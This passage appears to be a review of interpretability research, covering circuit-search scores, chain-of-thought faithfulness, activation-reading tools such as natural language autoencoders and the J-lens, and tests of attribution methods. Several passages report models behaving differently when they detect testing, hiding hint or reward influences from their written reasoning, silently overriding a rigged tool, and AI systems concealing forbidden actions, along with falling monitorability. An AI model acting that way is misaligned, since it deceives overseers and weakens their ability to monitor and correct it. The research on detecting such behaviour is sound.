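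Each graph explains one feature, such as "cat eyes", at one place in the picture and one step. Producing a graph takes about 40 minutes on a high-end chip, and it starts with roughly 10,000 nodes. Combining nodes for the same feature at different places reduces these to about 1,000, and pruning removes more than half of those. The graphs reproduced a known pattern in which early steps depend more on the prompt and later ones more on the emerging image.

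To test a graph, the team multiplied a feature's activation by a chosen number and looked at the finished picture. Multiplying by zero removes the feature, and multiplying by a number above one strengthens it. They ran ten such experiments on sets of prompts. People compared each changed picture with the original without knowing which was which. In half of the experiments, three people judged every pair.

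Some experiments examined the generator's bias towards certain colours. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features that were only active at the same time. The second comparison suggests that the graph provided information about influence that activity alone did not.

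The team chose its cases after looking at about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if they could draw a testable hypothesis from it, whether or not the test later succeeded. This protects against reporting only successes, but it doesn't provide a success rate for graphs in general. The transcoders covered only 16 of the network's 57 blocks, so the graphs leave out most of the steps between a feature and the finished picture.

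### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers often use software to search for a circuit, a small set of connected parts that carries out a task. The software scores each candidate by replacing the signals outside the circuit and measuring how closely the output matches the intact model's. Circuit researchers call this score "faithfulness", though it measures only one aspect of whether an explanation matches the computation.

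Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the score can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size. They judged the circuits on 100 new prompts, and for most tasks the better circuit was the one that more often matched the intact model's answers, including its mistakes. Four of their tasks used language models that people had already studied by hand. In one, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In another, it completes a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first.

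Among circuits produced by four common search methods, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. To rule out a fault in the search methods, a second test used circuits made by swapping parts in and out of known ones. The score still ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, the error rate for the task with years rose to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuits were on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

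Part of the reason is that a circuit can closely match the model's probabilities and still favor a different answer. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 55% and "John" 45%, while circuit A gives them 90% and 10%, and circuit B gives them 48% and 52%. The study's main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the intact model's probability for each answer and q is the circuit's. Lower scores are better, so B, at about 0.01, beats A, at about 0.41, even though only A favors "Mary" as the model does.

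Geng and colleagues also blame the replacement signals. A circuit's parts normally work with signals from the rest of the network. Once those signals are replaced, a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements rather than because it does what the model does. The team took 100 cases in which the wrong circuit consistently scored higher and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. Because these were selected cases, the result shows that replacement contributes to the problem but not how much it contributes overall.

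The measure used to judge which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, and a circuit could reach the right answers differently from the model. When the replacements came from other prompts, wrong choices among the edited circuits lost only 1 to 4 points on average in the four language tasks. The score is therefore useful, but a high score alone is weak evidence that software has found the circuit the model uses.

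### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Problems like these have led some researchers to give up on a complete account for now. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards the earlier goal had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still had large, persistent errors, and networks often compensated for an intervention, which made its effect hard to interpret. Most methods also struggled with large models that reason at length and use tools.

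The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and regrets measuring progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for the features to be useful. Tests on practical tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but other methods do better once researchers know what they want to study.

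Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model could often detect that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a pattern for "this is a test", then subtracted that pattern from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers learned that the model's good behaviour depended partly on detecting tests, although they understood very little of its computation.

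Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and want researchers to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks. They do not say that it is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. A reader commenting on the post objects that the most important discoveries would have failed this test, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a fair objection to demanding a use in advance, but it is less convincing against checking results, because the team also counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as success.

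### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, the debate turned to whether researchers had been wrong about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that superposition was mostly a misreading. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped to find the original examples of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new account is that the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share.

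In InceptionV1, the image network behind those examples, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had an obvious meaning. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to poor tools. After design changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same network size and training data. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. In versions with fewer neurons, the neurons stood for broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds. Superposition would instead predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

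For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main role, about 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (The estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

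Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

The percentages depend on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages. Someone who expects neurons to make sense could find a connection between many pairs of topics. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on any single figure.

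Two critics think the essay promises too much, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall outlook much. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

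Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label describes when a neuron is active but not how later neurons combine it with others, just as equal SHAP scores can hide the difference between the AND and OR models. People could label nearly all of the millions of neurons in a large model and still be unable to follow a single long computation.

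Later results support the narrower claim that neurons are useful units. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss of one kind of language model by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on a small share of its neurons at any moment, although Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too.

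In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Neurons chosen by meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing those neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped uncover hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. These results are better evidence than neuron labels alone because they include interventions, but detecting and steering a behaviour do not require tracing all the steps that produce it.

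### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic, the source of the Dallas example, has also moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. Lindsey added that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of detail.

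Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour. Neither reason implies that complete tracing is impossible. DeepMind's announcement is stronger evidence that tracing is difficult, because that team cited disappointing results.

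Some of Anthropic's newer tools turn activations directly into words, without building a graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. Another, the J-lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it in *Circuits Updates*.

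## Do accounts in words describe how a language model reached its answer?

Sometimes they do, but even a fluent account can omit what determined the answer or describe a method the model never used. How much an account can reveal depends partly on where its words come from.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The model takes its own earlier words as input for later ones, so this text can affect the answer. If a user asks for an explanation afterwards, the model produces it in a new computation, so it cannot have affected the answer. Some tools translate a model's activations into words, but the translation may be wrong.

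### How Claude added 36 and 59

The 2025 study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues that contains the Dallas example also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Even if the estimate only places the sum between 88 and 97, the two results together give the answer, because 95 is the only number in that range ending in 5.

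When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, then adding the tens. That method also gives 95, so a reader couldn't tell from the answer alone that the explanation is wrong. The explanation probably differs from what the model did because the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying, but had to find its own way of doing them during training.

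The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. This is one sum in one model, so it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong. A chain of thought might have been more accurate here, because if the model had written out the carrying before answering, the written digits would have become input to the next steps, and the model could have used them.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Hint experiments test whether a chain of thought mentions something known to have influenced the answer. They usually work like this:

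1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned biases in their prompts when explaining their answers. In one version, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always "A". Biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the bias, giving other reasons for the wrong answers instead.

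Those models lacked the long training in written reasoning that later models received. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models that had this training. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

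In a similar case from 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its background instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the team could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. The result shows that such an omission can happen in a newer model, but not how common it is.

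Hint experiments give clear evidence of unfaithfulness because the researchers know what changed the answer. But they test for only one influence, the hint, so a chain of thought that mentions it could still be wrong about everything else that influenced the answer.

### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

To judge ordinary reasoning with no planted hint, one would need independent evidence of what the model computed. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to get it from circuits. Their method, published in May 2026, takes these steps:

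1. Split the chain of thought into sentences and choose a few tokens in each. The software prefers tokens that the model was unsure about and whose replacement changes what follows.
2. Trace which internal features contributed to those tokens, using transcoders.
3. Compress each sentence's circuit into a short list of numbers, and link the sentences into a graph according to their order and similarity.
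4. Build a second graph by the same rule from the model's average activations for each sentence.
5. Measure how far apart the two graphs are. If the distance is above a threshold, label the reasoning unfaithful.

The team trained the software on labelled examples to give small distances for faithful reasoning and large ones for unfaithful reasoning. On reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B about logic, facts, mathematics and biology, its results matched the labels 69 to 78% of the time. A language model given only the text matched them 53 to 74% of the time, so evidence from inside Llama seems to help.

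But the labels came from people, who looked for signs such as a chain of thought that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. Nobody had checked the labels against what the model actually computed, so the software may have learned to detect what looks unfaithful to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human judgment in tests of faithfulness applies here. The second graph is also made from activations, so the method never directly compares what a sentence means with what the model did. A detector trained on one subject did not always work on another. When mathematics was involved, most scores fell to less than half of what training on the target subject achieved.

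### When a model has to write its steps down

One objection to the hint experiments is that they use questions a model can answer without writing anything, so the written reasoning is optional, whereas harder problems may require it. A model's fixed number of layers limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next token. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, models handle complex problems by writing down an intermediate result and then using it as input.

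Suppose a problem takes 50 sequential steps and a model can do at most five of them per token. The model then has to pass results on through its own text at least nine times. A reader has a good chance of seeing those results in the text, and changing one of them should change the answer.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, argues that models have the strongest incentive to write out intermediate results on the hardest tasks. The argument is based on how the models work rather than on an experiment, but it seems right. It does not imply that harder questions always produce more faithful reasoning. A hint can let a model skip the work however hard the question is, which may be why Chen and colleagues found fewer mentions of the hints on their harder set. A model may also need to write down a number without needing to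 explain why it chose its approach.

The reviewer also expects this advantage to fade, because larger models can do more steps before they have to write anything.

### Reasoning that newer models leave unwritten

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (late 2026) concludes that chains of thought will become less informative to monitors as models become more intelligent. Models got better at solving problems without a chain of thought when their initial training made them better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture. Later stages of training can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, which loosens the link between the text and the computation. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

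OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone don't explain the drop.

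The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributes the change to a technique that also improved the model's performance. This explanation would fit OpenAI's finding about architecture. Anthropic has seen a similar trend in Claude Mythos 5.2.

Monitorability can fall even if every sentence Astra writes is accurate, because the text as a whole may cover less of the computation. The measure concerns only whether an observer can spot certain behaviour, so it does not show what share of the computation is missing. But anyone who relies on chains of thought as explanations will probably get a less complete account of a more capable model.

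### From activations to text and back

Tools that read activations don't depend on what the model chooses to write. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone:

activation h → description z → reconstructed activation ĥ

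The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. At first, the verbalizer produces nonsense when it receives an activation, so the team starts with a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 reads short pieces of text and summarizes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

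The main training then needs no summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes a description, and the reconstructor turns it back into numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make closer matches. Together they minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

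1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. If the average error is 0.15 and the average distance is 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm-up typically gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from false text

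This formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote "apple" for every medical text and "pear" for every legal one, the reconstructor could learn the code and recover the activations well, although every description would be false. In early runs without the warm-up, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

False details can also persist because they are nearly right. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The name still indicated the right subject, so it could help the reconstructor. The warm-up summaries may also introduce errors, since they are one model's guesses about another's internal processing.

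Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by reordering the points in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. These changes would destroy most codes but lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on what the words mean.

The team also checked claims about the input against the input itself. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging whether any single claim was true.

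These checks work only for claims about the text a model has read. There is no similar way to check what the model was "planning" or "suspecting", so the team changed descriptions and observed the effects. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line ending in "grab it" to rhyme, and a description of its activation at the end of that line suggested it was going to use "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

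The same technique worked on the request for an odd number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence than the rhyme example because the edit did not mention odd numbers.

Other methods also supported the descriptions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum using a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, which led the team to find faulty training examples that paired translated questions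 with untranslated answers.

The descriptions can also include things a model never writes. On 10 of 16 standard tests, they indicated in more than 5% of transcripts that Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote this. Making the test questions more realistic lowered this percentage or left it unchanged. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because nobody knows the true rate.

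Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test by other means. The tool does not show which part of an activation led to a description or how the model combined information across its layers. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading the descriptions for an entire long transcript is impractical.

### The J-lens

The J-lens takes less compute and produces single words instead of sentences. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic study. It looks for words that the model would be more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, if an activation were increased slightly.

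The answer depends on the context, so the researchers average it over 1,000 prompts. For each layer, this gives a table of numbers J:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation at that layer, and h_final is an activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. To read an activation, the software multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual final step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

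When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

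The lens can also show several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything before its answer. The number 21 rose to the top of the readout first, followed by 42 in later layers and 49 near the end. A chain of thought would probably have contained the same numbers, but the model did not need to write them to reach its answer.

### What the J-space leaves out

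Each token has its own pattern in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the activations that can be produced by adding together a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations but has a large effect on multi-step answers. To measure this effect, the team used 90 questions with an unstated middle step. Without using the lens, they found the pattern for that step in each question, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside.

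| Part the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 61% |
| Outside the J-space | 28% |
| Outside, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the outside part's effect therefore passed through the J-space too.

Other tasks hardly depend on the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

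So the model can use information in ways that its reports do not reflect. This may help explain why, in the addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku could add but described its method incorrectly, though the two results come from different models and tasks. The paper links the J-space to a theory of conscious access in people, but takes no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### Criticism of the J-lens

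Anthropic's reviewer was persuaded by the evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared internal "working memory", but thought the lens gave only an approximate view of it. The swaps might also have worked because the pattern for a middle step, such as France, already contains part of the answer, Paris. If so, swapping the middle step and swapping the answer should work at about the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the middle step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which counts against this explanation.

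The reviewer was less convinced by experiments that removed the patterns for words related to testing and then let the model write at length. Removing a word's pattern also makes the model less likely to write that word, and this alone could change what it does next. The reviewer thought the lens was better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. It shows which intermediate results a model holds, but little about how the model computed them.

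Some of the lens's limits come from its design. It has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "prompt injection". It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so "dog", "man" and "bite" could appear whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space contains such relationships and found that the lens picks up what the model would report about who did what, but not the underlying links between the concepts. It may therefore be hard to tell a harmless situation from a harmful one that involves the same concepts.

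Averaging over many prompts is another source of error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives conditions under which the average comes close to the best possible linear readout, and shows how a model's nonlinear steps make it deviate from that readout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that readouts in the later layers mostly reflect the output the model is about to produce.

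The J-space may also leave out what matters for a particular decision. In one experiment in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping everything outside the J-space lowered the model's acceptance score from about 0.47 to 0, while swapping only the J-space part left the score almost unchanged. Anyone relying on the lens in that case would have been looking at the wrong part of the activations.

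Attempts to reproduce the results have had mixed success. The reviewer's team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller, older model. The two results are compatible because Gurnee and colleagues studied large models and do not know whether small ones have a similar workspace.

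It is also unclear how much the lens adds to reading what a model writes. A reader commenting on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* described using the lens to detect when a small Qwen model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The reader had decided in advance that a gap this small would not count as an improvement.

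## How can one test whether an explanation matches the computation and helps people?

Researchers test whether an explanation matches the computation by changing an input, the model's weights or an internal value, or by planting a known mechanism in the model. They test whether it helps people by comparing decisions made with and without it. Any one of these tests can mislead. In experiments so far, adding explanations to predictions has improved people's decisions only slightly.

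### Deleting the inputs that score highest

The deletion test is one of the most popular checks on attributions. For an image, it works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value, such as grey, and record the model's output.
3. Replace more and more pixels in the same order until nothing of the original image is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and calculate the area under the curve.

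If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly, so the area should be small. The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that these tests don't require knowing the right explanation in advance, because they rely only on the model's output.

Deletion tests can be unreliable because a photograph with grey holes is unlike anything in the model's training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which hiding unimportant regions of medical scans pushed the predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. A deletion test could therefore give a high score to an explanation that highlights regions unrelated to the tumour. LIME and SHAP also hide parts of the input, so the same bias can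 distort both the explanation and the test.

### Methods that disagree

The choice of replacement value can also determine which method scores best. Suppose a pneumonia score adds 3 points for each degree of fever above 37°C and 1 point for each day of coughing. A patient with a temperature of 38°C and a five-day cough has 3 + 5 = 8 points. The plain gradients, which are the effects of one more degree or day, are 3 for fever and 1 for coughing. Gradient × input multiplies these by the patient's values, 1 degree above 37°C and 5 days, which gives 3 and 5. The two methods rank the symptoms differently, although both describe the model correctly.

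| Change in the test | Points after changing fever | Points after changing cough | Method with the right ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | 5 | 3 | Gradient × input |
| Lower the value by one | 5 | 7 | Plain gradient |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for all linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Gradient × input and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score when the test replaces values with zeros, but plain gradients get the best possible score when the test adds random noise. The team also compared more than 15 attribution methods on one image network, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that the ranking depended heavily on the replacement. A developer could therefore choose a replacement that favours a preferred method.

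Methods also disagree about real data, as the two kinds of Shapley score that Létoffé and colleagues compared did on handwritten digits.

In tests by Picard and colleagues, insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason, since about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real ones. A method can score well by making a blank image recognisable in a few steps, even if it doesn't explain the original prediction.

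Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, exploited this weakness. They designed attribution maps to maximise the insertion score, and these maps scored higher than all the others they tested. When they disabled the parts of the network that had supported the original prediction, the maps kept about 80% of their score. The highlighted pixels could therefore produce the right output through a different computation from the one the maps were supposed to explain.

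People can also manipulate explanations. Imperceptible changes to an image can transform its attribution map without changing the predicted label, so a harmless-looking explanation does not prove that the model is harmless.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced a test that does not require any change to the input:

1. Produce an attribution map for a trained image network.
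2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers and produce the map again.
3. Continue backwards, one block of layers at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map of a bird photograph matches the trained network's map, the map cannot be showing what the trained network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test because their maps changed when weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a trained model.

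In a second test, the team trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so its map looked sensible even though there was no sensible rule to explain.

The result can depend on how researchers compare the maps. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after researchers randomised several blocks, but many scores changed sign, and the correlation between the new and original scores fell to about zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that integrated gradients therefore fails the test if researchers ignore the signs and passes if they include them. Some methods also fail because of the task chosen for the test, not because they ignore the weights.

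*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to a model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A program that converted the weights into meaningless scores would pass a test of this sensitivity, because new weights would produce new scores.

### Planting a known mechanism

Researchers can also generate data in which they know which variables determine the outcome, train a model on it, and check whether the explanation identifies those variables. But if another variable predicts the outcome equally well, the model may use that one instead, and researchers will wrongly reject an explanation that is faithful to the model.

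In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating synthetic activations. They created 3,200 random patterns to serve as the true features and added about 20 of them together to make each activation, a list of 100 numbers. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder to recover the patterns.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, yet one of those three found only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The best found 43% of the features and the others found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

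A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The exact recovery rates may not apply to real networks, because the experiment assumes superposition, which Cammarata disputes.

The team then trained autoencoders on real language models, but kept part of each one at or near random values. These versions scored almost as well as normal ones.

| Measure | Normal autoencoder | Partly random version |
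|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic rating of how interpretable the features are | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a targeted fact by intervention | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even the intervention test did not separate them, although one of the partly random designs could still adjust its features somewhat, so the comparison was not with pure noise. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They also found that, in many settings, autoencoders got similar reconstruction and interpretability scores whether the model was trained or random.

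### Intervening on internal parts

Interventions can show whether a circuit matters to a model's behaviour, but a single intervention may give the wrong impression. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines two complementary scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit disabled) / (normal performance)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else disabled) / (normal performance)

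AND and OR models could each be built as a small network, with one part that detects a cloudy patch and another that detects fever. The table shows the scores for the patch detector when tested on patients with both signs.

| Network | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |

The necessity score alone would not show the patch's role in the OR network. Large networks often have backup routes like this, so researchers rarely find a small circuit that is both necessary and sufficient. According to the review, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. The scores also depend on what replaces the disabled signals, which is one reason Geng and colleagues found that a worse circuit could get a better score.

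### Five parts of an evaluation

The review recommends judging an explanation of a model's internal steps on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of changing each part? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Performance retained when a reconstruction replaces the real activations |
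| Stability | Does the result survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds or reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Effects of disabling these parts, or all the others |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand and predict the model? | Accuracy at predicting outputs with the explanation, minus accuracy without it |

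One measure of completeness is

(loss with reconstruction − loss with part disabled) / (original loss − loss with part disabled)

If the original loss is 2.0, disabling a layer raises it to 6.0, and the reconstruction gives a loss of 2.4, the result is (2.4 − 6.0)/(2.0 − 6.0) = 0.9. As Bushnaq warned, the 0.4 rise in loss can still be serious, even though a result of 0.9 looks nearly complete.

The review recommends that researchers report results for all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple methods, because many papers show only selected examples or favourable measures. It acknowledges that other measures are possible, that some thresholds are arbitrary and that testing everything would take a lot of resources.

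Although the framework is for internal methods, much of it applies to other explanation methods too. The deletion test is meant to measure the attribution faithfulness of LIME and SHAP scores. Stability matters for LIME because it uses randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs can give different scores. Completeness is harder to judge, because SHAP scores and a baseline value add up exactly to the prediction but may not describe the whole computation.

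Testing the causal validity of input variables can show which inputs are necessary or sufficient for a prediction, but not which internal steps produce it. An additive model's curves are a faithful and complete explanation because they are the model's computation. Developers still need to check whether retraining changes the curves and, as with every explanation method, whether people can interpret and use them.

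### Why a faithful explanation may not help

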